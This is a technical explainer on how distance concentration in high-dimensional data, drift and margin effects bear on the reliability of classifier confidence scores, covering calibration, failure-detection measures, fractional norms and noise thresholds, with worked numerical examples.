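# Distance concentration in high-dimensional data and the reliability of classifier confidence under drift

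## Classifier confidence, distance and drift

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing an object, called its features, and returns a label for the object. The number of features, $d$, is the dimension of the data, and it can be large. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compares detectors of malicious Android apps that use 10,000 features of each app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls, to label it "malware" or "benign". Most classifiers also return a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how much to trust the label.

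Many of these scores are distances of some kind. When $d$ is large, the differences between distances tend to shrink relative to the distances themselves, an effect called distance concentration. The data that reach a deployed classifier also change over time, which is called drift. Does distance concentration make confidence scores unreliable, and does drift make the problem worse? When a deployed classifier makes confident mistakes, how many come from distance concentration, and how many from other causes that resemble it?

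### Margin scores and distance scores

A neural network computes a score for each class, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and assigns the label with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores to positive fractions that add up to one, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the largest fraction is the usual confidence score. With two classes it equals $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two class scores. The gap is zero exactly on the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, so softmax confidence is a margin score, with the margin expressed on another scale. Linear classifiers such as the support vector machine give the distance to the boundary directly, which is also a margin score.

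A distance score measures how far the input lies from the training data, without using the boundary. It can be the distance to the nearest training example, for instance, or to the average of the predicted class. The distance doesn't have to be computed from the raw features. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses the 512 numbers that an image network computes just before its class scores. It averages these numbers over the correctly classified images of each class, then measures the distance from a new image to the average of its predicted class.

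A two-dimensional example shows how much the two families can differ. Class A is a round cloud of points centred on (−2, 0) and class B is an equal cloud centred on (2, 0), both normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each direction. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, and at a point $(x_1, x_2)$ the class score of B exceeds that of A by $4x_1$.

| Input | Distance to boundary | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest class centre |
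|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the centre of B | 2 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| (2, 30) | 2 | 0.9997 | 30 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | above 0.999999 | 8 |

The point (10, 0) is far from both the boundary and all the training data, and its softmax confidence is higher than at the centre of the class. The point (2, 30) is unlike anything in the training data but gets the same confidence as a typical member of B. Distance scores would flag both points. They would not flag (0.1, 0), since about one point in six lies farther than that from its own class centre. The label there is not much better than a coin toss, but only the margin shows this.

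Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call a classifier distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily with distance from the training data. They argue that a standard network does not guarantee this, because its confidence depends on where the input lies relative to the decision boundaries. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, describe the same limitation but warn against relying too heavily on two-dimensional drawings of it. On image benchmarks, softmax confidence separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones much better than chance. They suggest this is because a deep network filters its input for the features that distinguish its own classes, an effect the drawings leave out. An unfamiliar image contains few of these features, so the activations in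 the last layer are weak or oddly combined, and the gaps between class scores tend to be small.

### Calibration and error ranking

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, gets eight right, and assigns each a confidence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches the frequency of correct predictions, but the scores are useless for finding the two mistakes. Anyone who wants to keep the best five predictions has to pick blindly, and the expected error rate stays at 20%. Now suppose the eight correct predictions get 0.51 and the two wrong ones get 0.50. A threshold between these values removes both errors, so the ranking is perfect, even though every stated confidence is wrong by about a half. For this reason, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat calibration and ranking as independent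 requirements. They argue that any use that only sorts predictions or cuts them off at a threshold needs the ranking alone, since labelled validation data can supply the threshold.

Engineers often correct poorly calibrated confidences by using held-out labelled data to fit a function that maps the raw confidences to better calibrated ones. If that function is strictly increasing, it leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged. The most confident 70% of inputs, for example, are the same before and after recalibration and contain the same errors.

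Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, work through the one partial exception. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all class scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With two classes the confidence becomes $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, which still rises with the score gap $\Delta$, so the order of the inputs by confidence cannot change, but with three or more classes it can. For example, inputs with class scores (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at $T=1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T=3$, which reverses their order. The higher temperature brings both of the first input's lower-scoring classes considerably closer to its top class, whereas the second input's runner-up was already almost level with its top class. Such reversals require finely matched class scores. On CIFAR-100, a collection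 of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration and left the ranking roughly unchanged. Histogram binning, which replaces all confidences within an interval by a single value, harms the ranking because it creates ties like those in the ten-prediction example.

Rabanser and Papernot measure the shortfall by comparing a classifier with an oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. Let $a$ be the accuracy on all inputs and $c$ the coverage, the share of predictions accepted. The oracle's accuracy on accepted predictions is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. The selective-classification gap at coverage $c$ is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy when its confidence score determines which predictions are accepted. In the ten-prediction example, $a = 0.8$. At coverage 0.5, the oracle's accuracy is 1 and the tied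 confidences give 0.8 on average, so the gap is 0.2. The gap is about 0.09 at coverage 0.9 and zero at full coverage, where every prediction is accepted.

The gap has an upper bound in five parts:

$$\text{gap}(c) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The Bayes term covers inputs whose labels are partly random, the approximation term covers models too weak for their task, and the statistical term covers the finite size of the test set. The last term covers imperfect training and drift. The ranking term is the accuracy lost purely by accepting the wrong inputs, and it is the term that a better confidence score can reduce. The oracle is a severe standard. When labels are partly random, no function of the input can fully separate correct predictions from wrong ones, so even an ideal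 score leaves a gap on noisy data.

In the experiments, averaging five independently trained networks narrowed the gap most. The gap widened as image corruption grew more severe and was also wide on tissue slides from a hospital not represented in the training data.

### Input drift and real drift

Drift is any change over time in $p_t(x, y)$, the joint distribution of inputs and labels at time $t$. This distribution factors into $p_t(x)$, which describes which inputs arrive, and $p_t(y \mid x)$, which describes which labels go with them, and either factor can change.

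Input drift occurs when the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels stays the same. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather classifier trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. Real drift occurs when the rule itself changes. The paper's example is diagnosis from symptoms after a new strain of an illness appears, when the same fever and cough point to a different disease than before. The two kinds of drift often occur together. Either can be sudden or slow, and old conditions can return with the seasons.

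Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, list "virtual drift" and "data drift" as names for a change in the inputs, and note that some people reserve "concept drift" for a change in the rule. *CaDrift* (2026) uses "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs and "distributional shift" for a change in the rule. Many papers use "drift" and "shift" interchangeably, and Herzog and colleagues say in a footnote that they do so.

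*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) counts changes in class frequency as virtual drift, on the grounds that the decision boundary stays valid. By Bayes' rule, however, $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. If fraud rises from 1% to 3% of payments, while fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before, a payment that used to have a 50% chance of being fraudulent now has about a 75% chance. This change in $p(y \mid x)$ is real drift under the definitions used here, and it spoils the calibration of any classifier that learned the old frequencies.

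The remedy depends on the type of drift. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining after real drift, but reweighting or collecting more data after input drift, where retraining wastes labels and can degrade calibration. The type of drift matters even more for confidence, because a fixed classifier computes its confidence from the input alone. If the labelling rule changes but the inputs do not, its confidence stays the same while its errors increase.

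### Confidence before the labels arrive

A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only months or years after approving the loan, so it cannot yet compute its classifier's accuracy on recent cases. The confidence score is available immediately with each prediction, and for a classifier in use it is often the only signal about the quality of individual decisions. Operators of data streams use this score in three ways.

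A system can abstain by withholding its least confident predictions or passing them to a person, but drift can remove the benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks for satellite images under increasingly severe shifts and measured the accuracy gained by dropping the least confident 10% of predictions. The gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident networks it turned negative, meaning the dropped predictions were right more often than the ones kept.

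Experts also use confidence to choose which cases to label. They have time for only a small part of the stream, so they examine the cases with the lowest confidence, and the classifier then learns from their labels. Herzog and colleagues simulated this by labeling 400 of the roughly 1,700 to 5,600 apps that arrived each month. A poor confidence ranking wastes the experts' time and leaves the next version of the classifier without the examples it most needs.

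The remaining use of confidence is as an alarm for drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes how operators track uncertainty in place of the error rate, and warns that this fails when the rule linking inputs to labels changes. Alarms based on the errors themselves avoid this problem but have to wait for labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm set to fire when precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) dropped by more than 5%. It fired soon after the damage began when labels arrived immediately, but never fired when they arrived a month late. The month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so the result depends a good deal on the simulation's length, but no alarm of this type can fire before its labels arrive.

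Abstaining and choosing what to label depend on how predictions rank by confidence. An alarm that estimates the error rate from average confidence depends on calibration, which must hold under the drift the alarm is meant to detect.

### Measures

Failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as one half. Ten predictions with two errors make 16 such pairs. If all confidences are 0.8, every pair is a tie and the result is 0.5, the expected value for a random score. If the confidences all differ and the errors rank third and tenth from the highest, the tenth is below all eight correct predictions and the third is below two, so the result is 10/16, or 0.625.

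A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, against coverage. For the ranking just described, the risk is zero at coverage 0.2, rises to a third at 0.3, and falls to a fifth at 0.5. The area under the curve is the risk averaged over all coverages. Subtracting the oracle's area gives the excess area, which is the selective-classification gap averaged over all coverages. An error near the top of the ranking is among the accepted predictions at almost every coverage, so the area penalises confident errors heavily. Two scores with equal failure AUROC can have very different areas.

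Specialists disagree about whether to prefer failure AUROC or the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) favours AUROC, because a more accurate classifier has a lower risk-coverage curve even if its confidence is no better at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues favour the area, because some methods of computing confidence alter the classifier itself, and a method that adds easily spotted errors can raise failure AUROC while making the system worse. Both objections are sound. AUROC suits comparisons of several confidence scores on one fixed classifier, while comparisons across different classifiers need both the area and the accuracy.

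Gogulapati compared several scores for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Failure AUROC was 0.923 for softmax confidence and 0.822 for distance to the class centre. Combining softmax confidence with entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax fractions are spread, gave 0.924, and adding the distance lowered this to 0.881. The comparison used a single training run, unshifted images and a deliberately crude distance, so it provides little evidence about drift or better distance scores. It does show that a distance score can perform clearly worse than a margin score, such as softmax confidence, on familiar data.

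FPR95 is the usual measure for out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a source the classifier did not train on. It is the share of these inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, so lower is better. Papers on failure detection, such as *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), list a measure of the same name that uses wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar inputs. The two measures can give very different results. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier of apes and bears that is given an ape of a breed missing from its training data. Even if the classifier answers "ape", accepting the input may count as a failure in a test for unfamiliar inputs, while accepting a familiar bear that the classifier has mistaken for an ape counts as a success.

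## Proofs about distances in high dimensions

The distance between two points combines one difference per feature. With many features, large and small differences average out, so most pairs of points are at similar distances. This effect is called distance concentration, and for independent features it follows from a few lines of algebra.

### Independent features

The squared Euclidean distance between points $x$ and $y$ is a sum of $d$ terms:

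$$D^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

If the features are independent and share one distribution, every term has the same mean $m$ and the same variance $v$. The means and the variances both add up, so $D^2$ has mean $dm$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{dv}$. Its relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is $\sqrt{v}/(m\sqrt{d})$, which shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows.

If each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, the squared difference of two values averages 1/6 and the fourth power of the difference averages 1/15, so each term has variance $1/15-1/36=7/180$. $D^2$ then has mean $d/6$ and variance $7d/180$. Its standard deviation is 37% of its mean at $d=10$, 12% at $d=100$ and 3.7% at $d=1000$.

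The relative spread of the distance is about half that of the squared distance. At $d=1000$ the average distance is 12.9 and the standard deviation is 0.24. At $d=10{,}000$ the average is 40.8 and the standard deviation is still 0.24. As $d$ increases, the distances grow, but the differences between them stay the same size.

Relative contrast is much smaller in high dimensions. Suppose we measure the distances from a query point to 1,000 random data points at $d=1000$. The nearest is typically about 12.2 away and the farthest about 13.6, a relative contrast of 0.12. In two dimensions, the farthest of 1,000 points is dozens of times as far away as the nearest.

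### A general condition for concentration

Real features are rarely independent. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved concentration under a much weaker condition. Let $D$ be the distance between a random query and a random data point, under any distance function, and let $p$ be any positive constant. The condition is that the relative variance of $D^p$ vanishes as $d$ grows:

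$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{\left(\operatorname{E}[D^p]\right)^2}\;\to\;0$$

The theorem then states that, for a fixed number of data points and any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability tends to 1 that the farthest point is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest. In other words, the relative contrast goes to zero.

The proof divides $D^p$ by its mean, which gives a quantity with mean 1 and a variance that tends to 0 as $d$ grows. When $d$ is large, this quantity is almost certain to be close to 1. Because the number of data points is fixed, all of their distances are close to the same value at once, including the smallest and the largest. The ratio of the largest to the smallest therefore tends to 1.

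This argument does not assume that the features are independent. In one of the paper's examples, all the features correlate with one another, each with a larger random component than the last, and the condition still holds. In a simulation with a million data points, Beyer and colleagues found that these correlated features behaved almost exactly like independent uniform ones. For the uniform features, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest at $d=1$, but only about four times as far at $d=20$.

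The theorem gives no rate of concentration, and concentration can be very slow. In another of the paper's examples, feature $i$ is normally distributed with variance $1/i$, so later features matter less. The condition still holds, but the mean of $D^2$ grows only as the logarithm of $d$. At $d=1000$, the relative spread of $D^2$ is still 24%, compared with 4.5% for 1,000 normal features of equal variance.

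The fixed number of data points is also a restriction, since more points make very near and very far ones more likely. *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (Giannella, 2009) removes this restriction for data that fill the unit cube without extreme peaks in density. Concentration persists as long as the number of points grows more slowly than exponentially in $d$. It fails for a large set of queries once the number of points exceeds $[4(1+\varepsilon)]^d$. At $d=20$ this is more than a trillion points, so collecting more data is not a practical way to avoid concentration. However, the limit on density excludes data that lie close to a line or a curved surface inside the cube.

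Beyer and colleagues also describe data for which the condition fails. If every feature is a copy of the first, all the points lie on a diagonal line, and adding features doesn't change the ratios between their distances. If every feature is a mixture of the same two random numbers, the distances behave as they do in a plane, however large $d$ is.

Clustered data are another exception, and the most relevant one for classifiers. If the data form tight, well-separated clusters and the query falls inside one of them, that cluster is clearly closer than the rest, although distances within it still concentrate. If the query can fall outside all the clusters, the choice of nearest cluster becomes as arbitrary as the choice of nearest point is when distances concentrate. Drift can cause this by giving a classifier inputs that belong to none of its training clusters. The labels for these inputs are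 then less reliable, but the distance score may still be useful, because an input between clusters can be about equally far from all of them and still be much farther from each than that cluster's own members are.

### When distances stay spread out

Beyer and colleagues proved that if the relative variance of distances goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, so does the relative contrast. Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, that if the relative contrast goes to zero, so does the relative variance. Distances whose relative variance does not vanish therefore keep some contrast in any number of dimensions.

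The converse requires a sample large enough for the average of $D^p$ to lie between the smallest and largest observed values. The proof also implicitly assumes a limit on rare, very large distances, which could otherwise keep the variance high even when almost every sample shows no contrast. For Euclidean distance, bounded features rule this out if the average squared distance grows in proportion to $d$.

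To find realistic data with lasting contrast, Durrant and Kabán studied a model in which a few hidden factors influence many features:

$$x_i = a_{i1}y_1+\dots+a_{iL}y_L+\delta_i$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the factors, the constant $a_{il}$ is the strength of factor $l$'s effect on feature $i$, and $\delta_i$ is independent noise. In a table of exam marks, for example, one factor might be general ability, which raises a student's marks in every subject. Two students who differ in ability differ in all subjects, so these differences add up as $d$ grows and don't average out.

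Without noise, distances in this model generally do not concentrate. With noise, they stay spread out if the combined contribution of the factors grows as fast as $d$. In practice, the factors must affect a constant share of the features. If new features contain only noise, that share falls towards zero and distances concentrate again.

The remaining contrast depends on the share of features that the factor affects. Suppose there is one factor, the factor and the noise are standard normal, and a share $r$ of the features have coefficient 1 and the rest 0. The relative variance of $D^2$ then tends to $2/(1+1/r)^2$, and its square root is the relative spread. If the factor affects every feature, the relative spread never falls below 71%. At a share of 10% it can fall to 13%, and at 1% to 1.4%. Distances in this last case never fully concentrate, but the limit is no higher than the relative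 spread of $D^2$ for 10,000 independent normal features, so a data set can fall outside the theorem and still have almost no contrast.

For normally distributed data, a single formula covers all these cases. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the variances along the principal directions, the uncorrelated directions into which the variation of the data divides. The relative spread of $D^2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_d^2}$$

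The number $d_{\text{eff}}$ is one measure of intrinsic dimension. It equals $d$ when all the variances are the same and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. When the $i$-th variance is $1/i$, it is only 34 at $d=1000$.

The formula also helps explain why Durrant and Kabán found no concentration in simulated data with up to 1,000 independent factors. They concluded that a large number of hidden factors does not by itself make distances concentrate, contrary to a common conjecture about intrinsic dimension. But they drew all the coefficients at random between 0 and 3. Since none are negative, the factors all tend to move the features in one shared direction. About three quarters of the variance lies along it, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ is less than 2. When they made the coefficients of different factors orthogonal, which removes the shared direction, concentration appeared as the number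 of factors grew. The conjecture therefore fails if intrinsic dimension means the number of factors, but holds for normally distributed data if it means $d_{\text{eff}}$.

### Fractional norms

If Euclidean distances concentrate, another distance might do better. The usual candidates form a family with one parameter $p$:

$$D_p=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-y_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Euclidean distance has $p=2$. With $p=1$, the formula sums the absolute differences, which gives the Manhattan distance. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest difference counts. Values below 1 give the so-called fractional norms. These break the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point can be shorter than the direct route.

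In 2001 Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim argued in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* that small values of $p$ counteract concentration. Their main result, as Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) restate it in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, concerns two random points in the unit cube. The expected gap between their distances from the origin behaves for large $d$ like

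$$\frac{G}{(p+1)^{1/p}\sqrt{2p+1}}\;d^{\,1/p-1/2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. The gap grows as $\sqrt{d}$ for $p=1$, stays constant for $p=2$ and shrinks for $p=3$ or more. For $p=0.5$ it grows as $d^{1.5}$. This looks like a strong argument for small $p$.

But the distances grow too. A typical point in the cube is at distance $(d/(p+1))^{1/p}$ from the origin, so the gap relative to this distance is $G/\sqrt{(2p+1)\,d}$. This relative gap falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for every $p$, and a smaller $p$ only increases the constant factor.

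*Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse* (Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban, 2020) tested the proposal in simulations and on real data. In the simulations, smaller $p$ did give greater contrast. In the 2001 experiment, samples of ten points at $d=100$ had more contrast under $p=1$ than under $p=2$ in 98% of trials. With 100 points, Mirkes and colleagues found this in essentially every trial. But as $d$ grew, contrast fell in the same way for every $p$ they tried.

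They then compared eight values of $p$, from 0.01 to infinity, on 37 two-class problems with between 4 and 5,000 features. The classifier assigned each point the majority label of its 11 nearest neighbours. Greater contrast did not improve accuracy. The value $p=0.01$, which gives the most contrast, was among the worst, along with $p=\infty$. Values in the middle of the range did best, and a test corrected for multiple comparisons found no significant difference between $p=0.5$, $p=1$ and $p=2$.

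In their abstract, Mirkes and colleagues call these three values statistically indistinguishable, which is slightly too strong. When they compared the values in pairs, without correcting for multiple comparisons, Euclidean distance ($p=2$) was in most cases slightly but significantly worse than the other two. So there is some evidence for preferring $p=1$ to $p=2$, but none for choosing $p$ below 1.

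For any fixed $p$, the contrast vanishes as the dimension $d$ grows. Tyukin and colleagues proved that choosing an ever smaller $p$ as $d$ grows does not prevent this when the features are independent, share a distribution without heavy tails and rarely fall very close to zero. Distances from the origin then concentrate exponentially fast in $d$, at a rate with a positive lower limit that does not depend on $p$. For uniform features between −1 and 1, for example, the chance that a point is at least 20% farther from the origin than is typical is at most about $0.981^d$ for any $p$, which is about 2% at $d=200$ and less than one in a hundred million at $d=1000$.

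Their results also show how little a smaller $p$ gains before the limit. For the distance between two uniform random points, the relative spread is approximately $\sqrt{(5+p)/(4(1+2p)\,d)}$:

| $p$ | Relative spread at $d=100$ | Relative spread at $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 0.59% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 0.71% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.83% |
| close to 0 | 11.2% | 1.12% |

Going from $p=2$ to $p=0.5$ has about the same effect on the spread as halving the number of features.

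However, Tyukin and colleagues showed that a small enough $p$ does prevent concentration around the typical distance if each feature is exactly zero with some fixed probability. For very small $p$, $|x_i|^p$ is close to 1 for any nonzero feature and 0 otherwise, so the sum is roughly the number of nonzero features. Raising that number to the power $1/p$ magnifies even small differences between points. But with many more points than features, many points must share the same count, and their distances fall into at most $d+1$ groups.

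A tiny change, such as setting a small random fraction of the entries to zero, brings almost any data set under this exception. The change destroys a little information and cannot add any, yet a small enough $p$ then produces arbitrarily large contrast.

### Contrast without information

Many of the features used to detect malicious apps take only the values 0 and 1, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. The difference between two apps on such a feature is 0 or 1, and raising either number to the power $p$ leaves it unchanged. So if two apps differ in $k$ features, their distance is $k^{1/p}$.

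Suppose one training app differs from a new app in 90 features and another differs in 110. The ratio of the distances is $(110/90)^{1/p}$, which is 1.11 for $p=2$, 1.49 for $p=0.5$ and about 500 million for $p=0.01$. Lowering $p$ increases the contrast without adding information, because the order of the distances is the same for every $p$. The first app is always nearer than the second, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes the same predictions, and a distance score gives the same error ranking.

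More generally, applying a strictly increasing function to the distances can change the contrast but not the order of the points. For example, squaring the distances roughly doubles their relative spread when that spread is small. When features take more than two values, changing $p$ can reorder the neighbours because it changes the weight of large differences relative to small ones. This reordering can improve or harm a classifier, but the contrast does not show which.

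In the experiments that Tyukin and colleagues repeated, the effect of $p$ varied with the data. On the Madelon data set, where only five of the 500 features are informative and the rest are redundant or random, accuracy was 63% for $p=0.5$ and 56% for $p=2$. On Gisette, which has 5,000 features, accuracy was 78% for $p=0.01$ and 96% for both $p=1$ and $p=2$.

### Signal and noise

Beyer and colleagues had good reason to worry about low contrast. If all the points are almost equally far away, a small error in the data could make a different point the nearest. But whether it does depends on the size of the error relative to the gaps between the distances, not on the size of the distances themselves.

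In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) treat each observed point as a true point plus noise that is independent across features and points. For a query $x$, its true neighbour $y$ and a more distant point $z$, they work out how likely the observed $x$ is to be closer to the observed $y$ than to the observed $z$.

Let $g$ be the true gap in squared distance, $\|x-z\|^2-\|x-y\|^2$. The noise changes the observed gap by a sum of $d$ random terms. For large $d$ this sum is approximately normal, with a standard deviation that grows at least as the square root of $d$. The probability of the correct order therefore approaches $\Phi(\zeta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and

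$$\zeta=\frac{g}{\sqrt{2d(\mu_4+3\sigma^4)+8\sigma^2\left(\|x-y\|^2+\|x-z\|^2-\langle x-y,\,x-z\rangle\right)}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\mu_4$ is its average fourth power. The first term under the root comes from the noise alone, and the second from the noise acting on the true differences. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric, that $\mu_4$ is finite, and that no single feature dominates the true distances.

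If the true difference in each feature is bounded, the probability of the correct order tends to 1 when $g$ grows faster than $\sqrt{d}$ and to one half when $g$ grows more slowly. The amount of noise per feature affects the probability at any particular $d$ but does not change this threshold.

Suppose the noise is standard normal and the query and its true neighbour coincide before the noise is added. Then $\zeta=g/\sqrt{12d+8g}$. At $d=10{,}000$, a rival at true squared distance 1,000 from the query still appears farther away than the true neighbour about 99.7% of the time, and one at true squared distance 100 does so about 61% of the time. The noise adds about 20,000 to every squared distance, so even the rival at 1,000 appears only about 2.5% farther away than the true neighbour.

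Contrast and reliability can even move in opposite directions. Let the true gap grow as $d^{0.75}$, which is faster than $\sqrt{d}$ but slower than the noise in the distances:

| $d$ | True gap $g$ | How much farther the rival looks | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 7.6% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 0.8% | above 99.9999% |

For gaps above the threshold, neighbours become more reliable even as distances concentrate. Vandaele and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 10,000 features. Relative contrast went to zero for gaps above and below the threshold, but neighbours became random only for gaps below it.

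The theorem compares one neighbour with one rival, but a search finds the true neighbour only if it looks closer than every rival. In the example above, if there are 1,000 rivals at true squared distance 1,000, between two and three of them on average will look closer than the true neighbour. The true neighbour will still usually be among the nearest few, and a classifier often needs only most of the near points to have the right label.

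Reducing the number of features before computing distances does not always help. Vandaele and colleagues placed 25 points along a line, added noise and tried to recover their order with six standard dimension-reduction methods, including principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. As $d$ grew, the results generally improved above the threshold and worsened below it. The exception was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input, which had trouble converging when $d$ was large. More points delayed the decline for principal component analysis and two other methods, because these can average the noise over many points.

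### How irrelevant features dilute a distance score

The same threshold applies to a distance score used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the familiar data consist of $d$ independent standard normal features, and the score is the distance to their centre. An unfamiliar input follows the same distribution, except that one feature is shifted by 5 standard deviations. The shift adds 25 to the average squared distance. The squared distance of a familiar point has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 4.5 at $d=10$ and 141 at $d=10{,}000$. The shift therefore stands out at $d=10$, but at $d=10{,}000$ it is much smaller than the ordinary variation from the other features.

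The AUROC here is the chance that a shifted point is farther from the centre than an unshifted one. The table compares the shift in one feature with a very small shift in all of them:

| Shift | $d=10$ | $d=100$ | $d=1000$ | $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations in one feature | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.22 standard deviations in every feature | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

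In the first row, the shifted feature alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, but at $d=10{,}000$ the distance separates them barely better than chance. In the second row, any single feature separates the groups poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56, but the distance detects the shift more reliably as $d$ grows.

Concentration is equally strong in both rows, so it cannot by itself explain the failure in the first. The score fails there because the signal stays at 25 while the noise grows with $\sqrt{d}$. In the second row, concentration helps. The shift raises the average squared distance by about 5% at every $d$. At $d=100$, this increase is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between familiar points. At $d=10{,}000$, those differences have shrunk to 1.4% of the squared distance, so the 5% increase is easy to detect.

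Under input drift, a distance score reflects the total amount of change, whether or not the change matters for the label. If new malware differs from old malware in a single permission, its distance to the training data barely increases, even if that permission is decisive. If a sensor is recalibrated and all its readings shift slightly, the distance can rise sharply even though the classifier's predictions remain correct.

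The choice of $p$ affects which changes the score detects. With $p=\infty$, the score is the largest deviation in any one feature. At $d=10{,}000$, it detects the shift in one feature with an AUROC of about 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the Euclidean distance. For the shift in every feature, its AUROC is only about 0.59, while the Euclidean distance reaches 0.99. Choosing between them therefore requires some idea of how the data will change.

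### Applying the results to real data

The limit theorems describe what happens as $d$ grows without bound, but a real data set has one fixed $d$. It does not belong to any particular sequence of data sets with increasing $d$, so it neither satisfies nor violates the condition of Beyer and colleagues. Anyone with the data can still measure its relative variance and contrast at that $d$.

Independence is a more serious assumption. The theorem of Beyer and colleagues and its converse don't require it, but the results on fractional norms assume independent features, and the signal-to-noise threshold assumes independent noise. Real noise often affects many features together. For example, poor lighting darkens a whole photograph.

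Correlated noise can make distances less concentrated and neighbours less reliable at the same time. In the example with $d=10{,}000$ and a rival at true squared distance 1,000, suppose the total noise stays the same but is confined to 100 directions with variance 100 each. Noise alone then gives the squared distances a relative spread of 14%, compared with 1.4% before. But the random error in the gap is also ten times as large, and the chance of ordering the rival correctly falls from 99.7% to about 61%.

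Measuring contrast therefore cannot show whether the distances in a data set are informative. The true gap would show this, but only the noisy data are available, and Vandaele and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are hard to check in practice. Labels provide an indirect test. If a point's nearest neighbours share its label much more often than chance would predict, the distances contain information about the classes, however small the contrast. But this test uses past data, so its result may no longer hold after drift, which can change both the signal and the noise.

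## Proofs about margins and overconfident predictions

Margin scores can fail for reasons that have little to do with distances becoming nearly equal. Theorists have worked out four mechanisms in detail, and high dimension plays a different role in each. $n$ is the number of training examples throughout.

| Mechanism | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Random changes barely move the margin | the dimension $d$ |
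| Training margins collapse onto one value per class (data piling) | $d$ being at least $n-1$ |
| Logistic regression exaggerates its scores | the ratio $d/n$ |
| Networks grow more confident far from the data | distance from the data, at any $d$ |

### Random changes and the margin

A linear classifier computes the score $w\cdot x+b$, with one weight in $w$ for each of the $d$ features. If $w$ has length 1, the score is the input's margin, its signed distance from the decision boundary. When the input moves a distance $r$, its margin changes by $r\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and $w$. If the direction of movement is uniformly random, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, because the $d$ squared components of a unit vector add up to 1 and all have the same average. The typical change in the margin is therefore $r/\sqrt d$.

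A random change of length 10 moves the margin by about 7 in two dimensions, but by only 0.1 at $d=10{,}000$. If the features are independent and standard normal, the margins of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so a change of 0.1 is too small to notice. At $d=10{,}000$, a random change of length $r=30$ still moves the margin by only about 0.3, but the distance from the centre of the data separates changed inputs from unchanged ones with an AUROC above 0.9999.

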